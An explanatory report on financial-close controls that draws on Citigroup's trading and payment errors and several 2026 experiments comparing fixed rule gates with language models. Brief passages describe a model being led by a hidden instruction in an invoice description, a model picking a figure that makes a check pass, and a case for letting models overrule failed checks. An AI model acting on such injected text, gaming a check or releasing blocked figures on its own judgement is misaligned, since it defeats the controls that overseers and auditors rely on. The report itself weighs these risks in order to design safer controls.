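On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million in May 2024. The case is good evidence of what can happen when the person who made an error can dismiss the warning about it, although it involved trading controls rather than financial reporting controls, and no language model explained the warnings.

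According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. The trader then checked the total in a field that normally showed the units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software had replaced the price with −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A check that blocks on missing data, as the intercompany gate does, would probably have stopped the order.

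The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which an individual trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the software allowed the trader to dismiss together without reading them, and the trader did so. One soft limit of $100 million applied to the whole order, but its warning omitted the order's value because of the missing data.

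The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the order. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls stopped or suspended most of the rest. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the error cost it $48 million.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the total value of an order since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added a hard limit there 11 days after the error.

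During a financial close, a warning that the preparer can dismiss is at most a reminder. If the $450,000 difference triggered one of 700 warnings and one button accepted them all, the preparer could dismiss that warning without knowing about the difference. Each authorised exception should therefore cover only one finding, and someone other than the preparer should grant it.

Citigroup also had people assigned to notice such errors, but they didn't stop this one. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. A company that relies on a second approver should name a deputy for holidays and test that requests reach the deputy.

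The case also shows why exceptions need expiry dates. One control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

### When management overrides the control

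The Citigroup trader made a mistake, but the FCA notes that a hard limit on the whole order also reduces the risk of deliberate abuse. In financial reporting, the people best placed to abuse an exception are often the executives responsible for the controls. Auditors call such abuse management override and treat it as a fraud risk at every company.

Executives can tell staff to post an entry, change an estimate or approve an exception, and staff may fear losing their jobs if they refuse. At WorldCom, senior finance executives had staff record ordinary operating costs as assets, which made profits look higher. In June 2002 the company disclosed that it had misclassified more than $3.8 billion this way. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, therefore requires auditors to examine journal entries, look for bias in estimates and evaluate the business reasons for significant unusual transactions.

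An executive who wants to override a control can easily get plausible reasons from a language model. Because the model's answers vary, the executive can keep asking until it gives a convenient one. If the model attributes a difference to timing in 25% of runs, the chance of getting that answer at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The override request would then include one confidently worded explanation and omit the other four. The software should store every explanation it generates for a finding, along with the name of the person who asked for it, and show the approver the full list.

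The ordinary exception process offers little protection against override by senior executives because the controller usually reports to the chief financial officer. When a senior executive requests or approves an exception, the software should notify the head of internal audit and the chair of the audit committee, and finance staff should not be able to turn off the notice. The list of approvers needs the same protection as the rules, or an executive could add a cooperative subordinate to it.

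A company can also decide to allow no exceptions to some rules, such as the rule that a subsidiary's debits and credits must balance. Overriding that rule would do little except hide the problem. The intercompany rule probably needs an exception for goods that really are in transit. But two executives could collude to supply a false delivery record, so the approver should get the record directly from the carrier.

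## What experiments show, and the case for letting a model overrule a rule

A controller chasing a carrier's delivery record the night before a filing may wonder why a language model can't make the decision. A good model can read the invoice, the dispatch note and both ledgers in seconds. If it cites the right documents, it might make fewer mistakes than a tired person or a rule with an outdated limit.

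Six experiments from 2026 are relevant. Two used companies' real filings, and one used invented banking cases. The other three involved airline bookings, questions about written policies, and a simulated care home, so they are evidence about finance only by analogy.

### Taking decisions away from the model

A company can put its rules in the model's prompt and trust the model to follow them, or it can enforce them in separate software. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, compares the two. The researchers generated 300 banking cases per test condition, each with a risk score, an amount, a measure of how complete the file was, and flags for problems such as money laundering. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, had to approve, conditionally approve, escalate, defer or decline each case and give its reasons.

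In one version the model had only the written policy, while in the second, fixed gates decided about a third of the cases. For example, the gates declined any case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and deferred any file that was less than 15% complete. The second version also rejected very short or repetitive reasoning.

The researchers counted a deferral as empty if it didn't name details of the case or didn't explain why those details prevented a decision. An example is "Further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation." With the written policy alone, 27.3% of deferrals were empty, compared with 7.4% with the gates. The Matthews correlation, which is 1 when every decision is correct and about 0 for guesswork, rose from 0.43 to 0.88.

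Both gains are smaller than they look. The gates wrote their deferrals from templates, and the researchers gave every template full marks without scoring it. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty, no better than before. The drop from 27.3% to 7.4% was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gates had an obvious advantage in the correlation, because a set of rules produced the "correct" answers from the same kinds of data that the gates read.

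The experiment shows that a template reliably includes the relevant amount and limit, which supports using templates to restate failed checks. It provides little evidence on whether gates make better decisions than a model when no rule defines the right answer.

The researchers also reversed the order of the fields and softened the language about risk, without changing any numbers. This changed the decision in 33.3% of cases with the written policy and 26.0% with the gates. The gates read only the numbers and flags, so the changes with the gates came from cases the model still decided.

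When the researchers made the files less complete and removed some flags, the correlation fell to 0.285 with the gates and 0.204 without them. Part of this fall probably comes from the scoring. The researchers had fixed the correct answers before they removed the information, so a gate that deferred an incomplete file could count as wrong. Similarly, a gate that blocks a consolidation when an exchange rate is missing will sometimes hold up balances that agree, but a controller should still want the gate to block it.

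In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an AI agent on airline bookings. The booking software carried out any correctly formatted instruction, a weakness that a ledger can share. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers gave it an airline's policy and 50 customer requests, and ran each request five times. If the agent cancelled a booking against the policy, the software processed the cancellation and returned no error. In 78% of the failures, the final records were wrong and no tool had reported a problem.

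The researchers then added four fixed gates, which compared each proposed change with the booking data before it took effect. Successful runs rose from 74 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%) out of 250. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per version produced almost the same gain. The share of requests that the agent handled correctly all five times rose from 8% to 26%.

In one request, the customer gave false information to try to get a cancellation that the policy prohibited. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate looked up the booking and never received what the customer said, just as the intercompany gate never receives the words "goods in transit".

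But an agent blocked from a wrong action may not find the right one. On another request, the agent hit the same gate repeatedly and never found a permitted solution. Gates also did not improve results in a retail test where the software already refused forbidden changes. Successful runs went from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. If a company's ledger already rejects unbalanced entries, a second check for the same error is probably unnecessary.

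The care-home study, *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026), tested a mixed design in which a model makes the diagnosis and a formula decides the response. It simulated 30 elderly residents over 200 days. Every seven days a small model, Llama 3 8B, assessed the loneliest residents and scored the priority of social events and home visits. In one version, fixed formulas turned those scores into small changes in the programme. In another, the model received the summary figures and set the programme itself.

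Over four simulated runs per version, average loneliness at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.607 with the formulas and 0.687 with the model in charge, a difference of 11.7%. A programme that never changed scored 0.674.

The result is weaker than it seems, because the formulas gradually expanded home visits to the maximum. The simulation's goal was to reduce loneliness, and visits had no cost in it. A fixed programme that started at the maximum might have done better than either version, but the researchers did not test one.

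The design also does not separate the model from the decision as fully as a binding control requires, because the formula acts on the model's scores. It expanded visits if the average priority was above 0.75, so the model could change the decision by moving the average from 0.74 to 0.76. A gate that applied a fixed limit to a model's confidence score would have the same flaw, even though the limit is a rule.

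### When the rule makes the mistake

Reddy and colleagues also checked whether their gates had blocked the right actions, by comparing each blocked change with a correct solution to the request. They tested five gates, including one that they left out of the main experiment:

| Gate | Changes blocked | Rightly blocked | Effect on success of removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
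| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was right only 5% of the time. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate, which was never wrong. But removing that gate from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, which weakens the case for their attribution. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 requests, so the gates might be less precise on new ones.

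If a financial rule blocked 42 figures and only two were wrong, staff would soon request exceptions without checking the figures. A company should therefore keep the same kind of table for its own rules, recording the confirmed cause of every block. A rule that nearly always blocks correct figures needs rewriting, whether or not the company lets models overrule rules.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, provide the strongest evidence against letting rules make the final decision in every case. They wrote 600 tasks about invented policies on subjects such as data protection and cloud purchasing. A small model, Gemma 4, retrieved the relevant policy and classified something as not allowed, allowed under conditions or in need of human review. In one version, a rule-based check of the retrieved policy could then replace the model's decision.

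The rules changed 401 of the 600 decisions. They corrected 181 wrong ones, spoiled 137 correct ones and replaced 83 wrong decisions with different wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%, but the effect depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Model decides | Rules can replace the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
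| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The score was perfect because the correct answer to all 150 conflict tasks was "needs review", and the rules sent every conflict to a person. On the other 450 tasks, the rules reduced accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. A single expert wrote the correct answers. The researchers had also used earlier results on the same tasks to develop the rules, which should have made the rules look better than they would on new tasks.

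These rules had to interpret policy wording, which is much harder than subtracting one balance from another. The result is therefore a warning about using fixed rules for judgements, such as whether a lease contains an unusual risk, but not a reason to let a model decide whether $450,000 is more than $100,000. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues likewise recommend fixed control only where a policy is precise enough to write as a rule, for example when mandatory evidence is missing.

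### Fixed checks on real filings

The most relevant experiment, reported in *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 errors that XBRL US's rules had found in published filings by 319 companies. The errors involved the three rules on negative values, totals by category and sums of components. For each error, a system had to give the figure the company reported and the figure the rule implied.

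Fixed code that applied simplified versions of the rules got both figures right in 86.7% of cases. The full system added three AI agents. Two investigated each case with the help of the fixed checks, and a third had them look again if they disagreed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the full system scored 87.7%. It corrected 11 of the code's mistakes and changed one correct answer to a wrong one. Of the other five models, GPT-4o scored 87.0% and one version of Qwen matched the code exactly. The remaining three did worse than the code alone, including GPT-6.1 Sol at 84.0%.

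In the reverse comparison, the researchers removed the checks from the agents. On a sample of 300 cases, the score fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Sonnet and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting where that applied, so it may be capable of higher scores.

A large gap in the experiment is that it could not measure how often a system flagged a correct figure, because every case contained an error. A program that marked every case as wrong would have identified all 1,000 errors, although it would not have supplied the right figures.

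### Letting a model add a block

Wang and colleagues also tested a limited form of overruling. In one version, the agents had to follow the checks. In the other, an agent could report an error a check had missed if it cited evidence, but it was told not to dismiss an error a check had found.

They tried this with a narrow version of the negative-value check, which skipped many items, and with a wider one. The table gives the share of 300 cases in which both figures were right:

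| Model | Narrow check, followed | Narrow check, model can add | Wider check, followed | Wider check, model can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 73.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.3% | 59.7% | 80.0% | 77.7% |

When the rules had a large gap, Sonnet filled most of it. Qwen made the results worse, probably because a wrongly added error could change which expected figure the system reported. Even with Sonnet, extending the check helped slightly more than letting the model add errors to the narrow check (86.7% compared with 84.3%). Once the check was extended, the model added only two points.

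The wider check could also treat correct negative values as errors, which this experiment could not detect. The narrow check skipped those items because some of them, such as an accumulated deficit, can correctly be negative.

In the financial close, the same design would let a model stop a consolidation but never release one:

d = block if G(x, r) = block or the model reports a problem; otherwise allow

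This breaks the non-interference requirement, because different text from the model could change the decision. It still keeps the most important part of the requirement, since no text can turn a block into permission.

The drawback is false alarms. If 1,000 checks pass and the model wrongly flags 2% of them, reviewing the 20 extra findings at 12 minutes each would take four hours, half the time the team in the earlier example had before its deadline. Someone could also make the model flag everything by hiding an instruction in an invoice description.

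It would be safer for the model's objection to create a finding under an explainable rule. If the same objection keeps turning out to be correct, the controller can write a fixed rule for it. For example, if the model found repeated invoice numbers in three closes, that would be a good reason to add a rule that searches for them.

### Repairing a missing figure

A model can also supply a value that a rule needs but lacks. *FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that puts annual reports from the United States, Japan and China into a common format. Fixed code extracts 18 core items, such as revenue and total assets, and a model then reviews each one and either keeps the value, repairs it or sends it to a person.

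The system accepts a repair only if the item is of a repairable type, which usually means the value is missing or the code could not read it. The model must also cite evidence in the filing, and the new value must agree with that evidence. If any condition fails, the item goes to a person. The log records every decision with its evidence or the reason it failed.

The researchers compared this with a simpler pipeline in which a model did the reporting. Both used GPT-4o:

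| Filings | Accuracy, simple pipeline | Accuracy, FinReporting | Sent to a person, simple pipeline | Sent to a person, FinReporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.4% | 90.2% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| Japan | 88.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| China | 78.2% | 82.1% | 26.7% | 40.6% |

The clearest gain was in China, where the system had to read figures from PDF files, but it also sent many more items to a person there. Both systems had values for 63.3% of items in China, so the improvement did not come from filling more gaps. The evidence for the design is less persuasive than the design itself because Zhang and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for repairs or compare the system with its own rules alone.

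It does fit a real problem in the close. A gate should read balances from the ledgers whenever it can. But suppose B is a newly acquired company that sends its balances as a PDF, and the import program cannot read the amount B owes A. The gate blocks because a balance is missing. The model finds €3.75 million in the PDF and cites the page, and ordinary code confirms that the number appears there beside A's name. The gate then converts it to $4.35 million, finds the $450,000 difference, and blocks because of that difference rather than the missing balance.

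In this case the repair gave the rule something to check. If the model had instead overturned the block and explained that the missing balance was probably fine, the rule would never have run.

The distinction is less clear when the repaired number determines the result. Suppose the same PDF also gives B's total purchases from A during the quarter, €4.14 million. That converts to about $4.80 million, which almost matches A's balance. A model that picked this number would be citing a figure that appears in the PDF, and the gate would allow the consolidation. Yadav and colleagues found that models often make this kind of mistake when a field's name is ambiguous.

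Three restrictions would reduce the risk. The model should not receive A's balance or the tolerance while it searches, so that it cannot choose the number that makes the check pass. The decision record should mark the value as repaired and store the cited page. If the gate would allow the step because of a repaired value, a person should first compare that value with the document. If the gate still blocks the step after the repair, this comparison is unnecessary because the accountant will investigate the difference anyway.

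### Overturning a failed check

Letting a model clear a failed check is a bigger step, but the argument for it is serious. Rules can block correct figures, as the baggage gate did 40 times, and the people who review blocked figures also make mistakes. Suppose a company's rules block 100 figures a year, and ten of them are wrong. If hurried reviewers would clear three of the ten wrong figures and a model with access to the documents would clear one, strict separation would let through two extra errors a year and delay the 90 correct figures.

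Those numbers are invented, but nothing rules them out. None of the six experiments measured how often a model wrongly releases a blocked figure in a company's accounts. Wang and colleagues let models add errors, Zhang and colleagues let them fill gaps, and in the other studies fixed rules or formulas constrained the model.

Advocates of bounded overruling would require the model to cite evidence, as FinReporting does, and have software check that evidence before the override took effect. For goods in transit, the software could check the same dispatch and delivery dates as the exception to the intercompany rule described earlier.

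But if software can check those dates, the company can write them into the rule, as that exception does. The model would then find the order number and the documents, the software would get the delivery date from the carrier, and the gate would allow the adjustment because the rule permits it. This would keep most of the speed of an override without giving the model any authority.

If the condition is too vague for software to check, such as "the evidence adequately explains the difference", the model's judgement decides the result, even if software confirms that the cited pages exist. The model's mistakes may also be less independent than people's. A hundred reviewers will misread different documents, but one model that tends to attribute differences to timing could release the same kind of error in every subsidiary. Anyone who discovers this tendency can exploit it, for example by attaching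 a dispatch note to every false invoice.

Some unusual cases will still fall outside every written exception, and a model might judge them well. A company that keeps the separation accepts some delay while a named person decides these cases. The delay should be tolerable if such cases are rare, which the company can check by counting exceptions.

### AI as the control itself

Some finance professionals would instead let a company rely on AI as a control if it tests the results well enough. In June 2026 Financial Executives International (FEI), a US association of finance leaders, published a framework on AI and internal control over financial reporting. According to FEI's announcement (2026), controllers and chief accounting officers from Fortune 100 and other large companies wrote the framework with input from academics. It covers AI "embedded in a process or relied upon as a control".

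The reasoning is practical. Companies already use AI in journal entries and the close, and nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answer. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* therefore recommends testing outcomes instead, using one or more of four methods:

- people who intervene at important decision points
- performance tests on cases with known answers
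- an independent "challenger" model whose results the company compares with those of the main one
- continuous analysis of the results for unusual trends

FEI's approach is close to what others in the profession recommend, though FEI is not a regulator. COSO, whose internal control framework most large US companies use, has also published guidance on generative AI. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes a move from rule-based technology to models with variable results, which need continuous monitoring. SEC staff have not issued detailed rules. Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff eye AI reminders not prescriptive rules for financial reporting* (2026) reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, said in June that such rules would be hard to write while the technology changes so quickly, and pointed to COSO's framework and existing SEC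 guidance.

Outcome testing is a sensible way to judge a control that looks for problems no rule can define. For example, a model that reads every journal entry and flags suspicious descriptions may find errors that people would miss, and it doesn't need authority to clear any entry to do so. The company can test the model by planting errors and counting how many it catches.

A model that can release blocked figures would need much more testing. Suppose it wrongly clears a share p of bad figures. The chance that it gets through n independent test cases without a mistake is

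(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the model still has about a 5% chance of passing 299 cases in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a company therefore needs to test the model on about 300 bad figures and see no errors. The same test for a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000.

A group with 40 large intercompany differences a year, most of them harmless, could not collect that many real errors in decades. It could invent errors, but the test would then cover only the mistakes its staff had thought of. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. The intercompany rule needs only a few tests around its limit.

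A challenger model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. In the AUDITFLOW experiment, the two investigating agents both ran on Sonnet and disagreed about the error or the rule in only 8 of 1,000 cases. The system failed to recognise 54 of the errors, so in at least 46 of those cases the agents agreed on an incomplete or wrong answer. A challenger from another supplier would probably do better than a second copy of the same model, but it may have been trained on much of the same text about goods in transit.

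The model's estimates of its own reliability don't solve the problem either. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) notes that confidence scores, accuracy dashboards and logs need validation too. A 95% confidence score next to an explanation is useful only if someone has checked that explanations with that score are right about 95% of the time.

### Do better models weaken the case for separation?

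Better models weaken the part of the case for gates that depends on accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5.2, the success rate without gates rose from 29.6% to 61.2%, and the number of gated runs in which a gate blocked something fell from 83 to 43 out of 250. If that trend continues, gates will have fewer bad actions to stop.

The gates were still useful, raising GPT-5.2's success rate to 71.6%. The researchers ran this experiment only once, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. The gates made GPT-5.2 do worse on three requests, which suggests that a company should review its rules when it changes models.

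The evidence from real filings is similar. Wang and colleagues gave current coding agents 100 of the harder cases and let them write their own programs to analyse the filings. Among the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 got 83 right and GPT-6 Astra 85. With the ready-made tools and checks, they got 91 and 93. No agent solved any of the seven cases that compared a total with its breakdown, with or without the tools.

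In FinReporting, the choice of model hardly affected accuracy. On the US filings, six models from GPT-5.2 to the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite all scored between 90.0% and 90.2%. The share of items they sent to a person varied far more, from 8.9% for those two models to 100% for a DeepSeek model. A stronger model might therefore save reviewers' time without making the figures more accurate.

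Other reasons for separation don't depend on how often the model is right. Separation makes it possible to replay a decision years later, and it leaves exceptions to a named person, who can answer for them in a way a model cannot. Where an exact rule exists, even a perfect model could only match it, so giving the model power over the result adds risk without improving accuracy.

The case for separation is weakest for checks that require judgement, such as whether an unusual movement in costs has a satisfactory explanation. A company could test a model on these checks without letting it overrule any of them. At each close, the software would record whether the model would have cleared each blocked figure, and hide that answer from the reviewers. Staff would later compare the model's answer with the confirmed cause. If, over several years and a few hundred errors, the model would have cleared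 fewer bad figures than the reviewers did, the company would have evidence for a limited trial on small amounts.

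## Falling back to manual preparation when the system fails

All these designs assume that the software is running. During a close, the model's supplier may have an outage, an update may corrupt the figures an AI system prepares, or the server that runs the gate may crash. The company has to decide in advance which steps stop in each case, because staff who decide two days before a filing will be tempted to choose whatever lets them finish.

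### Why an error should block

If a balance or the exchange rate is missing, the intercompany check stops the consolidation (fail-closed) rather than letting it proceed (fail-open). The preference for fail-closed design owes much to the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and credited to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, a computer should refuse access unless a rule permits it.

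The argument for refusing by default depends on which mistakes people notice. If a programmer forgets a rule in a system that refuses by default, an authorised user can't get in and complains. If the system grants access by default, the forgotten rule lets in an unauthorised user, and nobody may find out. The same is true in the financial close. An accountant will report a wrongly blocked consolidation within the hour, but a consolidation that went ahead because the exchange-rate feed was down looks like any other.

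Another of their principles is that a system must check every access, including during recovery and maintenance. A company that uses its gate all year but bypasses it while restoring a crashed server breaks this principle when errors are most likely. They also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would apply it routinely, which is a good reason to keep a manual procedure to a few pages.

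Saltzer and Schroeder counted stopping authorised people from using a system as a security violation, and they described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### What to do when each part fails

| Failed part | What staff do | What can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Work from the finding itself or a fixed template | Everything the gate allows |
| AI system that prepares figures | Prepare the figures by hand and submit them to the gate | Everything the gate allows |
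| Gate | Wait for it to return, or carry out an approved manual check | Nothing until then |

The explainer's failure is the easiest to handle. If it fails, the accountant's screen can show a template message such as "Balances differ by $450,000. The limit is $100,000. No explanation is available." The last sentence matters because a reviewer could take an empty field to mean that the model found no problems.

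*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a steel surface inspection system with this kind of fallback. An image classifier identifies the defect, and fixed rules decide whether to accept, rework or reject the steel or send the case to a person. A language model then writes a report, which ordinary software compares with the stored result. If the report is inconsistent, incomplete or contains an unsupported claim, or if the reporting service is down, the software uses a template instead, and the decision stays the same. In a test under normal conditions, all 100 reports passed the comparison, so the software never used the template. A company can test its own template by disconnecting the model during a trial close.

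When the AI system that prepares figures fails, the gate needs no changes, because its function G(x, r) does not depend on whether a person or a program supplied the balance. Manually prepared figures must pass the same controls, which are probably more necessary for them. Suppose A has corrected its ledger to $4.35 million, and an accountant copying B's balance by hand types €3.57 million instead of €3.75 million. At $1.16 per euro, the typed figure is $4,141,200. The $208,800 difference exceeds the limit, so the gate blocks the consolidation.

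If the gate itself fails, the best remedy is a second copy of the same version on another server. A fixed program gives the same answers there, so the switch doesn't change any decisions. If both copies are down, two accountants can work through the intercompany check separately, using the current written rules, and compare their answers. They record everything the gate would have put in its decision record. Before the filing, the gate has to be running again and recheck every item they approved. This manual method suits a six-line rule, but nobody could check thousands of tagged figures by hand in the time available, so that step has to wait.

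A gate can also fail by allowing everything, which is more dangerous than a crash because work continues as normal. Every morning, the company should run a few cases with known answers through the gate, including the $450,000 difference. If the gate allows that difference, staff should treat the gate as down and recheck every item it has allowed since the last successful test.

The three parts may also fail together if they share a login service, a database or a supplier. Someone should therefore disconnect the AI supplier in a test and confirm that the gate still works.

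### What blocking costs

In *Route Before Response*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of fail-closed design in customer-service software. They wrote 600 test requests based on recurring patterns at a real financial institution. A language model reads each request and proposes a service and, if needed, the fund or account it concerns. Fixed code then checks whether the rules permit the service and whether the fund or account is on a registered list. If a check fails, the software asks the customer to clarify, postpones the request, passes it to a person or refuses it. The program won't start if someone has configured it to forward requests after an error, so a careless settings change can't make it fail-open.

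The researchers also ran the system with one check switched off at a time:

| Version | Valid requests blocked | Invalid requests forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1 of 114 | 0 of 166 |
| No permission rules | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| No lookup of funds and accounts | 22 of 22 | 0 of 18 |

Without the permission rules, the software forwarded every request it should have stopped. Without the lookup, it couldn't identify any fund or account, so it avoided unsafe mistakes only by also blocking every valid request that needed a fund or account identified. The researchers acknowledge that both results follow from how they built the system, so the numbers show the size of the trade-off but not how often such failures happen.

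When every component was working, the system blocked less than 1% of valid requests. When the model received the same rules and made the decision itself, it blocked two valid requests and forwarded one invalid one, so the fixed code had little advantage in accuracy. The system blocked far more valid requests when a component failed. A company will therefore probably improve availability more by paying for a second source of exchange rates or a spare copy of the subsidiary register than by loosening the rules.

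Caution about uncertain results can create a lot of manual work even when nothing has failed. The steel inspection system sends an image to a person if the classifier's confidence is below 0.90 or its two best answers are close. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya reported that only 33 test images, or 12.22%, qualified for an automatic decision. People would have to review the other 237, two of which the classifier had gotten wrong. A financial system with the same policy and rate would pass 790 of 900 reconciliations to staff, almost the same workload as a complete outage.

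### Letting low-risk checks fail open

Exceptions to fail-closed design can be reasonable. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that denying access may no longer be a sufficient default for connected devices, cars and planes. A car that refused to brake because a check had failed would be dangerous. Delaying a consolidation by a day rarely hurts anyone, but a blocked payroll run could leave employees unable to pay their rent. Checks on payments therefore need a different fallback from checks on published figures.

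Cost gives another argument. Let q be the share of items that are wrong, L the loss when a wrong item gets through, and D the cost of delaying a correct one. Failing open is cheaper if

q × L < (1 − q) × D

Suppose a check looks for a receipt with every $50 expense claim. If 2% of claims are false, letting them all through when the check fails costs an average of $1 per claim. If delaying a valid claim costs $5 in staff time, blocking them all costs an average of $4.90, so stopping the whole process would be hard to justify. But if one in 50 intercompany pairs contained a $450,000 error, failing open would let through an average of $9,000 of error per pair, far more than the accountant's time is worth.

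The weakness of this argument is that q may rise during an outage. The fault that stops the check may also corrupt the figures, and an employee who hears that nobody is checking receipts can submit a thousand false claims, which would bring the loss to $50,000. Saltzer and Schroeder thought people would fail to notice this kind of error.

The company can limit the damage if it lists in advance which checks may fail open and caps the total value of items that may go through while those checks are down. The gate should record these items as "not checked" rather than "passed", and run the missing checks before the filing. Failing open then seems acceptable, because the checks are only postponed. A check should fail closed if it can't be run before the filing, or if the items it covers could add up to a material amount.

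### Switching to manual work

The switch to manual preparation needs written triggers, because people tend to keep waiting when a failed system seems about to recover. The company could switch if the AI system starts more than four hours late, omits an account from its output or gets a case with a known answer wrong. A named person, or their deputy, makes the decision and records the time.

Staff then freeze the data by taking a dated copy of the ledgers and exchange rates, and the storage system seals the copy with a hash. Without it, one accountant might use Monday's balances and another Wednesday's, and the two would spend an afternoon investigating a difference that only reflects the dates. Staff list entries that arrive after the freeze separately and add them to the affected reconciliations at the end.

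Next, someone sorts the AI system's reconciliations into finished, half-finished and untouched. Preparers redo the half-finished ones from the ledgers. They can keep the finished ones if the gate accepted them and the system was working properly at the time. If a faulty update went in on Monday and nobody noticed until Wednesday, everything the system finished since Monday needs to be checked again.

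The company must also suspend the AI system's permission to post. Otherwise the system could recover overnight and post entries that staff have already made by hand, repeating the duplicate invoice problem from the $450,000 example on a much larger scale.

A second accountant reviews each manual figure by recalculating it from the source documents, and the figure then goes through the gate. Only reading through the first accountant's spreadsheet is much quicker, but it will miss any error that looks normal on the page.

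### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

Two years after its London traders made the $444 billion order in 2022, Citigroup made an even larger error in a manual workaround. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, report that in March 2024 a sanctions screen stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system.

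Citigroup's technology team told an employee to enter payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error. In April the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the posting, and Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

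No money left Citigroup, which told Fortune that other controls would have stopped any payment (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). That is plausible, since $81 trillion was more than 500 times the bank's market value. But the entry still reached the ledger, which controls in financial reporting are supposed to protect. Gandel and Franklin cite an internal report of ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024, and 13 the year before.

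The case is a strong reason not to rely on a second person's check alone. A control total would have been more reliable. Before entering the four payments, the employee would have recorded that they should add up to $280, and the software would have refused to post any other total. The backup screen also needed an amount field that started empty and had an upper limit. A finance department can apply the same controls to its emergency spreadsheets, which often contain old figures and formulas from their last use.

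At Citigroup, a comparison of balances caught an error that both the preparer and the checker had missed. Staff under pressure in a manual close may want to skip such comparisons because they come after what feels like the real work.

Citigroup concluded that it should keep eliminating manual processes. That would reduce such errors, but the employee was using the backup screen because the automated route had stopped working. If a company automates everything else, its employees will use the manual route even less often and be less familiar with it.

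### 300 hours of work in a 240-hour week

Suppose the AI system normally prepares 900 reconciliations, and an accountant needs 20 minutes to prepare each one by hand. Preparing them all would take 300 hours. Six accountants can work 240 hours in a five-day, 40-hour week, which would leave 60 hours of work, or 180 reconciliations, unfinished.

Small changes in the assumptions make the shortfall much worse:

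| Situation | Hours needed | Hours available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six start on Monday morning | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| The company waits two days for the system to return | 300 | 144 | 156 |
| A second accountant spends five minutes reviewing each one | 375 | 240 | 135 |
| Each reconciliation takes 30 minutes | 450 | 240 | 210 |

Independent review is mandatory, so a realistic plan starts from a shortfall of 135 hours. Waiting makes the situation worse, as the second row shows. It would be better to start the most important reconciliations by hand as soon as the system fails, even if the supplier promises a repair by the afternoon. If the system returns, the manual results can still be used to test it.

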